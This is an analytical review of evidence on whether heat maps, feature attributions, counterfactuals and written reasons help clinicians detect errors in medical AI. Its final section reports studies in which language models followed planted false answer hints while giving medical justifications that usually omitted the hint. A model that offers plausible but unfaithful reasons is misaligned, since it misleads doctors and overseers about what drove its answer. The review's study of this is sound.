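A heat map can reveal an error only if it looks different when the model is wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested an easier requirement. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working backwards, to see whether the maps changed as the network lost what it had learned. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from two other popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed nearly the same because these methods work partly as edge detectors and trace the outlines in any image. On a chest X-ray, such a map would follow the ribs whether or not the network had learned anything.

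Grad-CAM's success shows only that its maps depend on training. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) later tested eight methods on medical images for accurate location, dependence on trained weights, and consistency between networks. Every method failed at least one test. Networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities did so better than any of the heat maps.

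In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven did worse than a separate group of radiologists, particularly on small or complex-shaped abnormalities. One of their measures divides the area that two outlines share by the total area they cover. Suppose a heat map marks a single 5 by 6 cm cell that contains a round nodule 2 cm across. The nodule covers about 3 of the 30 square centimetres, so the map scores only about 10% even though it is in the right place.

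Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. A map that misses the expected area is therefore weak evidence of an unreliable output, though the confidence score may already indicate this. A low score on this benchmark doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. If the model relied on the edge of the film, a faithful map would mark the edge and score zero.

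*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is the most relevant test of whether explanations help users catch shortcuts. The researchers planted artificial signals in training images, so they knew which networks relied on a shortcut. Explanations were ineffective when users did not know which signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Heat maps also sometimes marked a planted signal that the network did not use, which could lead an auditor to reject a sound model.

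Heat maps have helped researchers find shortcuts that models use. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* cites DeGrave and colleagues, who examined models that detected Covid-19 on X-rays. Their heat maps, along with synthetic images that exaggerated the features the models responded to, suggested that the models relied on text markers and other features outside the lungs. But these researchers were specialists who compared many films and already suspected a problem, whereas a doctor on a ward sees one map for one patient and wants a diagnosis.

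Heat maps have not become much more reliable since. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that pixel-level maps are often noisy and can change substantially after small changes to the image. It also says that Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of the structures that matter to a dermatologist.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians could use heat maps to recognise a biased model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately how likely it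 was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Each clinician first assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with AI ratings, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. They assessed a ninth patient with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heat maps with the AI ratings and 231 to receive the ratings alone.

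One biased model gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Real models can pick up biases from their training data. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports the researchers' example of a model that might learn to underdiagnose heart disease in women because women were consistently underdiagnosed in its training data.

| AI shown | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
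|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each clinician made nine assessments with a biased model, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per clinician. MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning the extra mistakes were mainly diagnoses of illnesses the patients did not have.

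Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of that loss, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful benefit is still possible, since 7.2 points would be well over half of the loss, but a full recovery is very unlikely. With the standard model, the extra 1.5 points may also be due to chance, because the two intervals overlap heavily.

### Whether the trial was fair to heat maps

Jabbour told MDedge that the researchers meant the biased explanations to be obvious and expected participants to notice them, since the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes one of these heat maps, for a patient who did not have pneumonia. The colour covers the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, which reveal age, and leaves the lungs largely unmarked.

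This may not have been obvious to the participants. On a frontal film the ribs and spine overlap the lungs, so a blurry patch over bone can look like a patch over lung. A clinician who noticed the bones still had to realise that bone density indicates age, and that the model was using age to diagnose pneumonia. Even then, she might have seen nothing wrong, because pneumonia is more common in old people. But she already knew the patient's age from the description, so treating the rating as new evidence would have meant counting age twice.

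The participants were also the clinicians who decide on treatment, which MDedge lists as a limitation because other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. The trial seems a fair test of heat maps for general hospital staff, but a weaker test of whether a radiologist with practice in reading them could catch the same errors. It also measured accuracy over all assessments, not how often participants caught the AI's errors.

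Earlier evidence suggests that people may not use heat maps even when the maps contain a clue. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), participants decided whether image classifiers were fit to use. They relied mainly on the classifiers' predictions and failed to identify defective classifiers from the maps.

### Boxes compared with typical cases

A randomised experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024 compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations were boxes drawn on the patient's film, and global explanations were prototypes, or typical images of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside it. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, all in the United States. Each read eight films with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two.

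| | Boxes | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes improved diagnoses when the advice was right and made no reliable difference when it was wrong. When physicians saw boxes, they also agreed with the advice faster, whether or not it was correct, and the researchers warn that this could worsen overreliance.

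The results are slightly more favorable to boxes than that warning suggests. If boxes had only made physicians readier to accept advice, and no better at judging it, signal detection theory implies that the rate of correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong would have dropped to about 15%. It dropped only to 23.6%, which suggests that the boxes carried some useful information. This calculation is a simplification because it treats every wrong diagnosis as acceptance of the advice, when physicians could have made many other wrong diagnoses.

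When the advice was right, the benefit of boxes also depended on the confidence score beside them. Radiologists gained from boxes only when the score was below 80%, and the other physicians only when it was 80% or higher. The other physicians, who were less expert, may have found a precise box with a high score especially convincing. That would be dangerous when the advice was wrong, but there were too few decisions with wrong advice to tell whether it happened.

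Three radiologists, not a model, drew the boxes and chose the typical images, so even wrong advice came with a competent-looking explanation. In one case, the patient had a collapsed left lung, but the advice was pneumonia in the lower part of that lung. Only 4 of the 19 physicians shown boxes and 7 of the 39 shown typical images diagnosed the collapse correctly. A box around the supposed pneumonia gives a reader no reason to search the top of the lung, where trapped air is easy to miss.

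### The same films without explanations

Everyone in that experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether an explanation was better than none. An earlier study, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), allows a rough comparison. It gave the same eight films to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Again, six films came with right advice and two with wrong advice. The advice was labeled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist, and the label made no reliable difference to the diagnoses.

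When the advice was wrong, 27.5% of the radiologists misdiagnosed both patients and 28.3% rejected the advice both times. Among the other physicians, 41.7% misdiagnosed both and 17.3% rejected the advice both times. These figures imply that radiologists made the right diagnosis about 50% of the time despite the wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38%.

In a group with the same mix of specialties as the 2024 experiment, that would come to about 45%, compared with the 25% that physicians achieved there with explanations. The gap could mean that the explanations made wrong advice more convincing. But the two experiments recruited different people at different times, without random assignment between them, so a direct comparison is still needed before drawing that conclusion.

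Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who missed both errors as susceptible to bad advice. But each physician had only two errors to catch, so luck could explain much of this result. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of catching each error, 25% would miss both and 25% would catch both, which is close to what happened.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) later compared plain films with films that had the relevant area marked. Marking improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%, while the radiologists' gain of 3.4% could have been due to chance. But all the advice was correct, so a display that persuaded people to accept everything would have come out best. The researchers also excluded one of the eight patients from the analysis because that patient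 was healthy and there was nothing on the film to mark. There would likewise be nothing to mark when an AI wrongly reported "Normal".

Since all three experiments used largely the same eight films, they provide less independent evidence than their combined total of several hundred physicians suggests.

Searches for similar cases have been tested less on clinicians. One such display, 2-factor retrieval, was tested in the experiment mentioned earlier. It retrieves labelled X-rays and lets the physician decide whether they resemble the patient's. It improved accuracy, especially for radiologists who were unsure of their own reading. This fits the verifiability argument well, because radiologists can already compare two films.

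### Why the same display helps some clinicians and not others

Nicolson and colleagues tested their prototype model with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated the age of the fetus in 65 ultrasound images three times, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the model's estimate in the second, and in the third also saw the prototypes, with heat maps marking the matching regions.

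Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. It fell to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but that change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), and practice may have contributed because the explanations always came last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better, on average, by copying its estimates.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One participant wrote that seeing the relevant area improved their trust and understanding. Another lost interest in the model and stopped revealing its predictions, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the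 explanations helpful tended to have improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error), so ratings were more informative here than in most studies, although the correlation is uncertain with only ten people.

Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance on the model as appropriate for an image if the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate and the participant moved towards it, or if it was further away and the participant did not. Reliance was appropriate for 69.2% of images with explanations and 65.8% without, again a difference within the range of chance. Participants took 19.6 seconds per image with explanations and 17.2 without, which was also not a reliable difference.

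The task may have been an unusually unfavorable test of the prototypes. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of them was an expert at judging age by eye, and none had used heat maps before. One complained that some prototypes came from "gestations completely different from what was being looked at". Such a mismatch could be a useful warning, even though it sounds like a fault in the display. If a model estimates 30 weeks mainly because the scan resembles several from 18 weeks, a sonographer has good reason to measure the head.

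Dermatologists vary in a similar way. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to AI advice raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, got worse for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Some of that variation is presumably noise, since anyone's score changes a little from one set of images to the next. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the effects of four displays in dermatology also depended on the user's expertise.

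Part of the variation comes from how willing people are to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions with AI support. Relative AI reliance averaged only 10%, and relative self-reliance averaged 86%.

The dermatologists kept a right answer in about 86% of cases when the AI was wrong, but corrected a wrong answer in only 10% of cases when it was right. They mostly kept their first answer either way, which suggests stubbornness more than skill at spotting errors. Those who generally trusted technology more relied more on the AI, and those with more medical experience relied on it less. A better heat map will do little for doctors who ignore the AI, and a display that persuades them to rely on it may also lead them to accept its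 mistakes.

Staff who use these tools in practice describe a more cooperative process. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports interviews with people who screened for tuberculosis in Manila using software that gives a score and a heat map. They said that the heat map helped them find abnormalities and that disagreement with the software prompted them to examine the image more thoroughly. These impressions don't show how often the second look corrected an error by the software. They do suggest that readers check again when the software conflicts with their own assessment, which can happen only if they have already made one.

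### Which image errors the displays can expose

What a reader could notice depends mostly on where the misleading feature lies.

| Error | Heat map | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut outside the organ, such as a text marker | Colour falls on the marker | Matches may share the marker |
| Shortcut inside the organ, such as a tube | Colour falls in a likely-looking place | Matches may share the tube |
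| Shortcut spread over the film, such as blur | Nothing distinctive | Matches may share the blur, which is hard to see |
| Right place, wrong diagnosis | Same appearance as a correct output | Matches may look unlike the patient's film |
| Missed abnormality | Nothing at the abnormality | Healthy films that may look similar |

Heat maps work best when a model relies on an obvious shortcut outside the organ, such as a text marker in the corner of the image. Colour on the marker needs no interpretation, unlike colour on the collarbones. A shortcut inside the chest, such as a tube, is much harder to recognise. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that a model detected collapsed lungs far better in patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. The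 patients in danger are those who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet. A heat map that highlighted the drain would look reassuring because the colour would be on the correct side of the chest.

If the model has found the right place but misread it, the heat map adds no evidence about the diagnosis. The map may still save time when it highlights something a radiologist can recognise at once, such as a nipple shadow. But if it highlights a scar that resembles a tumour, she still faces the same difficult judgement. Seeing a few confirmed examples of both scars and tumours beside the film would probably help her more. If the display retrieves only images that support the AI's answer, she has nothing to compare them with.

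Gross shortcuts are also easier to find before doctors start using the tool. A hospital could run it on 500 old films, outline the lungs with separate software, and have someone inspect every film where most of the heat map's colour falls outside the lungs. A doctor on a busy shift could easily take one odd map for a glitch, but if 30 of the 500 films have colour on the same text marker, the hospital has a reason to send the tool back.

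## Explaining risk scores and treatment recommendations

Many medical AI systems use records and measurements instead of images. They may predict which patients will deteriorate, or suggest a drug and dose. Developers can't mark the evidence on an image, so they usually list the inputs that mattered most. A feature attribution assigns each input a number showing how far it moved the prediction.

### How Shapley attribution divides up a prediction

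The best-known method is named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the 1950s how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. A popular program called SHAP applies his idea to predictions.

Suppose that a model predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital from age and lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during severe infection. The software compares four predictions:

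| Values taken from this patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Lactate only | 40% |
| Age only | 15% |
| Both | 55% |

The model can't run with an input missing, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the results.

If the software adds lactate first, the risk rises by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. If it adds lactate after age, the risk rises by 40 points, from 15% to 55%. The Shapley contribution of lactate is the average, 35 points. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it contributes 10. The two contributions add up to the 45 points between 10% and 55%. With more inputs, the software averages over every possible order:

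contribution = average over all orders of (prediction after adding the input − prediction before adding it)

Twenty inputs can form more than a million combinations, so in practice the software often estimates this average.

Shapley values are easy to misread. A doctor who sees "age: 10 points" might think that a patient of typical age with the same lactate would have a risk of 45%, but the model predicts 40%. The gap arises because age and lactate together raise the risk by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method assigns half of that extra to each.

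### Errors that attribution reveals and hides

Attribution works well when one input is plainly wrong. Suppose a nurse enters a lactate of 2.1 as 21. The display then lists "lactate 21" first, with a large contribution to the risk score. Values that high are rare even among very sick patients, so a doctor who sees the entry will probably check the laboratory report, which takes much less time than reassessing the patient. A range check would also flag the value, but attribution also shows that the risk score depends on it.

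An error is much harder to catch when the lab value is correct but has a harmless cause. A seizure can raise lactate for an hour or two without any infection. If the model has no record of the seizure, the display shows lactate contributing 35 points, just as it would for a patient with sepsis. This explanation accurately reflects how the model calculated the score, and it makes the wrong score more convincing. Only a doctor who knows about the seizure can spot the error.

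Errors that lower a risk score are also hard to spot. If a lactate of 12 is recorded as 1.2, the score drops and lactate is no longer a main contributor, so a display of the top three inputs may omit it.

### Testing advice with rules and counterfactuals

A rule states the conditions under which the system gives its advice, such as "alert if lactate is above 4 and age is over 65". A user can check whether the patient meets the conditions and whether the rule makes medical sense. Suppose a model contains the rule "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia". It might have learned this because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who reads the rule can see that it would be dangerous to send such patients home. But few people could check a model made of 200 rules, and a rule that only approximates a more complex model may not be the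 real reason for the advice.

A counterfactual is the smallest change to the inputs that would alter the advice. Suppose the hospital's alert goes off at a risk of 30%. If the patient in the example were of typical age, the risk would still be 40%, enough to trigger the alert. With a typical lactate level instead, the risk would be 15%, too low for an alert. A counterfactual display would therefore name lactate, perhaps as "no alert if lactate were below 4".

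The doctor can use this counterfactual to check the alert. If her patient's lactate is 4.1, a small measurement error could have caused the alert, so she should repeat the test. If the display implied that a higher lactate would cancel the alert, she would have reason to doubt the model. The counterfactual doesn't show why the lactate is high, but if she knows that a seizure raised it, she can substitute a typical value and see that the model would then put the risk at 15%.

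Counterfactuals describe the model, not the patient's body, so lowering the lactate would not necessarily make the patient safer. The software also has to avoid suggesting impossible changes, such as making the patient 20 years younger.

### Antidepressant choices

The review by Jackson and colleagues includes 13 experiments on whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions. Five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. Researchers have been concerned about this since at least 2015. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) cites a study from that year, in which Bussone and colleagues used a mock-up of a decision-support system, as warning that richer explanations could lead to overreliance.

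*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) compared several explanations of drug recommendations. In the study, 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician decided on five cases without AI and 12 with simulated recommendations, a third of which were wrong. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as a poor (0), fair (0.5) or best choice (1), and clinicians received the score of the drug they chose. Without AI, they averaged 0.357.

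Some recommendations came with a list of four facts from the patient's history that supposedly contributed to the prediction. Others came with prescribing rules written by two specialists, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. Still others came with a placebo explanation, which was only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
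|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| List of patient facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored lowest when wrong advice came with a list of facts. Their score was reliably lower than without AI, but not reliably lower than with the same wrong advice and no explanation. The experiment therefore shows that the list did not prevent the harm done by wrong advice, but does not establish that it added to that harm. Clinicians were about equally confident in their choices whether the advice was right, wrong or absent, so they had little sense of having been misled.

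Correct recommendations did little to help clinicians. Those who saw the recommendations scored only 0.356, while always choosing the top one would have scored 0.667. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% of the time for those who said they were not familiar with it at all. Clinicians with greater familiarity also scored slightly lower, which suggests that they were rejecting advice in general rather than picking out the errors.

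Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable any one system was. The study is therefore a fairly pure test of whether they could judge advice from the case and the explanation alone.

### Safe and unsafe doses in intensive care

Doctors can compromise more easily on doses, because they can move part of the way towards a recommendation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Compared with doctors who saw no recommendation, those who saw the AI's doses changed the fluid rate by an average of 90 ml an hour. Those who also saw which inputs were most important changed it by 85 ml an hour. The explanation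 also made no difference to the dose of the blood-pressure drug.

Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. Some doctors said the listed inputs seemed physiologically implausible. The experiment did not separate good recommendations from bad ones, so it can't show whether anyone used the lists to catch an error.

A later experiment did make that distinction. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses, then saw the AI's doses and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The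 AI's doses were safe for four patients and unsafe for two, for example a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure was already high.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Treating these as a catch rate and a false rejection rate gives a d′ of about 1.5, compared with about 1.0 in the pilot experiment with nurses and physicians described earlier. The catch rate rises to 92% if it includes unsafe recommendations that led doctors to ask for a senior opinion. The false rejection rate probably overstates the doctors' mistakes, since nobody knows the ideal dose in sepsis and a doctor can reasonably object to a safe one.

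Every recommendation came with four explanations, so the experiment can't show how well doctors would have done without them:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, according to the model
- how the model expected the dose to change the risk of death
- the five most important inputs
- the three most influential training cases

Eye tracking suggests that the explanations weren't the main reason for the high catch rate. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed recordings of 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, but almost all the difference came from looks at the recommendation. Each explanation got 94 looks on average with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. With so few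 doctors, the study could have missed a real difference. Festor and colleagues found that doctors didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either.

Doctors most likely caught the unsafe doses because they compared the AI's dose with the one they had just chosen, and the unsafe doses were extreme enough to stand out. Less extreme errors would be harder to catch this way, as would errors in a busy unit where doctors see the AI's dose before they have thought about the patient.

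### Whether counterfactuals help people judge advice

Lee and Chew expected counterfactuals to make people think harder about an AI's advice by showing how it could have been different. They asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to watch videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth and score the quality of the movement. Participants gave a score, saw the AI's score, and could then change their own.

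In one condition, participants saw a chart comparing the patient's healthy and affected sides on the three most important measurements, chosen with SHAP. In the other, they saw the same kind of chart and counterfactuals. For example, they might read how far the measured shoulder and elbow movement would have to fall for the AI to rate the range of motion as limited instead of full. A therapist could then rewatch the video to check whether the patient's movement was close to that limit.

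Each participant judged eight videos per condition, and the AI was wrong on five of them. The table shows how many more outputs participants rejected when they saw counterfactuals. The percentages are calculated from Lee and Chew's counts.

| | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wrong outputs rejected | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Additional right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

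Lee and Chew conclude that counterfactual explanations reduced overreliance by 21%. But therapists rejected more right outputs as well as more wrong ones, and the two increases were almost equal, which looks more like general scepticism than better judgement. Laypeople did seem to become more selective about which outputs they rejected.

Even the laypeople's gain may be smaller than it looks. On the videos where the AI was wrong, seeing its output reduced their accuracy by 18.0 points out of 100 with the chart alone and by 14.0 points with counterfactuals. That four-point difference is hard to reconcile with 28 more rejections out of 50. Perhaps many of those who rejected the AI's score replaced it with another wrong score. The laypeople may also have found the videos in the counterfactual condition easier before they saw the AI's output.

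General scepticism is useful when five out of eight outputs are wrong, but with a more accurate system it would lead to many unnecessary rejections. Suppose that only 5% of 1,000 outputs were wrong and the therapists' rejection rates rose by the same amounts. They would catch about 16 more errors but reject about 271 more correct outputs. Counterfactuals also added 21 seconds per case for therapists, which would total nearly six hours over 1,000 cases, or about 22 minutes for each additional error caught.

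Participants rated the system as less useful and more frustrating with counterfactuals than with the chart alone. Their average trust was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 with the chart alone. The lower trust was more appropriate, since the AI was right on only 37.5% of the videos. Participants also accepted more of the AI's errors when they saw the chart alone.

Counterfactual explanations show which input values would change an AI's output, and some forms can increase people's reliance on the AI. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared explanations that gave single values with ones that gave ranges. Only the ranges made people rely on the AI significantly more than they did with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the display hid key inputs.

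### What clinicians do when they can inspect the evidence

AICare, a system used in Chinese hospitals, lets clinicians explore the reasons for a risk score further than a static list allows. It charts a patient's predicted risk across visits and lists the inputs in order of importance. Clicking on an input shows its history beside the risk curve. The importance figures come from the weights the neural network assigns to its inputs rather than from the Shapley method. A language model also writes a short summary.

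Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, who each judged five patients with AICare and five without. These eight were right in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%) with AICare and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.619). The AI was right on 80% of the same patients.

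The five senior clinicians among the eight improved from 56% to 80%, while the three juniors fell from 73% to 60%, a difference of two cases. These groups are too small to support any conclusion about experience. A greater concern is that confidence across all 16 clinicians rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, a statistically reliable increase, even though the improvement in accuracy was not statistically reliable. The study included patients for whom the AI was wrong but didn't report their results separately, so we don't know how often clinicians caught its errors.

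Screen recordings of 12 clinicians show that the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors, and moved between past and current results about four times as often. The seniors also took slightly longer with AICare than without it. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as seniors testing the AI's reasoning while juniors use it to organise their own.

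Zhu and colleagues liken this checking to the negotiation that Sivaraman and colleagues described, in which clinicians probe an AI's output before deciding whether to accept it. With treatment advice, clinicians can compromise, as the intensive-care clinicians mentioned earlier did when they accepted part of a recommendation and rejected the rest. Counting only accepted and rejected advice misses these compromises, even when they catch most of an error, as when a doctor prescribes the drug the AI recommended but halves an excessive dose.

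In the interviews, one clinician noticed that the AI's summary listed digestive disease as a risk for a patient whose record showed none, a clear error that anyone could confirm. Another distrusted the system because it prioritized cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted her medical knowledge. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a model can give a marker unusual weight and still predict correctly. A third said that the importance given to sodium and a hormone "opened up my thinking" and that she would look into the research.

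Judging advice by whether its reasons seem plausible can lead clinicians to reject correct advice based on patterns they don't know and accept wrong advice based on familiar ones. Checking the reasons is more reliable when it leads clinicians to a fact they can verify. One obstetrician questioned how AICare handled missing values. The software fills some gaps with the patient's last result or the median of other patients' results, so an input high on the list might be out of date or might never have been measured in that patient. Marking filled-in values on the screen would let clinicians see when a score depends on one and order a new test.

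### Medical evidence instead of model internals

Some clinicians who used AICare wanted it to link surprising findings to medical guidelines. Guidelines and published trials can help a doctor decide whether a model's advice is sound, though they don't show how the model reached it. In one of Jacobs and colleagues' cases, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, an antidepressant that guidelines advise against for patients with the kind of heart disease this patient had. A list of the facts that favoured the drug might omit the heart disease. A rule listing when to avoid venlafaxine would reveal the error, even if the model had ignored the heart disease.

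The prescribing rules in that experiment were a simple version of this approach and included reasons to avoid a drug as well as to choose it. When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored slightly higher with the rules than with no explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. An experiment would need roughly 11 times as many decisions to reliably detect a difference this size.

The evidence has to include reasons against the advice. If the software searches only for studies that support its recommendation, it can probably find some that favour venlafaxine too. Published evidence is also less useful for checking a risk score. A doctor can learn from a guideline that a lactate of 6 is dangerous in sepsis, but not whether this patient's risk of dying is 55% or 15%.

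## Written reasons from language models

With heat maps and feature attributions, the doctor has to work out why a patch of the image or a laboratory value should matter. A language model can write that the patient's fever, low blood pressure and high lactate suggest sepsis. A doctor can read that in seconds and check each finding against the record. But the model can write an equally fluent sentence supporting a wrong diagnosis.

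### How a model produces its reasons

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the patient's details and on everything the model has already written. The order of the answer and the reasons therefore matters. If the answer comes first, the probability of the whole output is:

P(answer | case) × P(reasons | case and answer)

The vertical bar means "given". The first term doesn't include the reasons, so they cannot have influenced the answer. The second term includes the answer, so the model tends to produce reasons that suit it.

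Suppose a patient has sharp chest pain, breathlessness, a slight fever and a swollen calf, and the model has already written "pneumonia". It is likely to continue "because the patient has fever, breathlessness and chest pain". All three findings are real and fit pneumonia, but the sentence leaves out the swollen calf, which suggests that a blood clot has travelled to the lung. Medical reports usually give the findings that support a conclusion, so the training data of a model trained on them contains many sentences like this one.

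The model can also write its reasons first, a method known as chain of thought. The probability is then:

P(reasons | case) × P(answer | case and reasons)

When a model writes its reasons before its answer, the reasons can influence the answer, but they may not. If the patient's details alone make "pneumonia" very likely, the model may give that answer almost regardless of the reasons it wrote.

### Whether the reasons are faithful

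Researchers can test whether written reasons are faithful by changing the question or the reasons and seeing what happens to the rest of the output. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models this way on four sets of medical exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", a small model from Meta still wrote about the acute illness and gave the same answer.

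The researchers reversed the severity of an illness, negated a symptom or changed the patient's age or sex. After 72.9% of these edits, the written reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. The team also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and had the models continue from there. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models. In a third test, nine models answered about as well without writing any reasoning, although a few did noticeably better.

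The 72.9% figure is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Two clinicians checked 197 of the edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model often had no need to change its answer. A model could also have used a new detail without mentioning it. The other two tests don't have this weakness, and they support the same conclusion. However, most of the models were small, and the researchers had stored only the answers from the three commercial ones.

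*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger commercial models from 2025 on 100 exam questions. Each model had to quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning. The researchers then blacked out one quoted part at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

That figure probably understates how much the quoted findings mattered. One question described a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare inherited disease. A model that used all four findings could still get the answer from any three. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound.

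The result of their test with hints is harder to explain in other ways. They added a false hint to each question, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" when option B was wrong.

| Model | Wrong hints followed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | About half the time |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

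The hint had clearly determined many of these answers, yet two of the models almost always gave medical reasons without mentioning it. A doctor could cause a similar problem by typing "I think this is pneumonia, do you agree?" If the model agrees and lists supporting findings, she may mistake its answer for an independent second opinion, even though it partly reflects her own. The effect would probably be smaller, because a doctor's suspicion is a weaker cue than a line claiming to give the correct answer.

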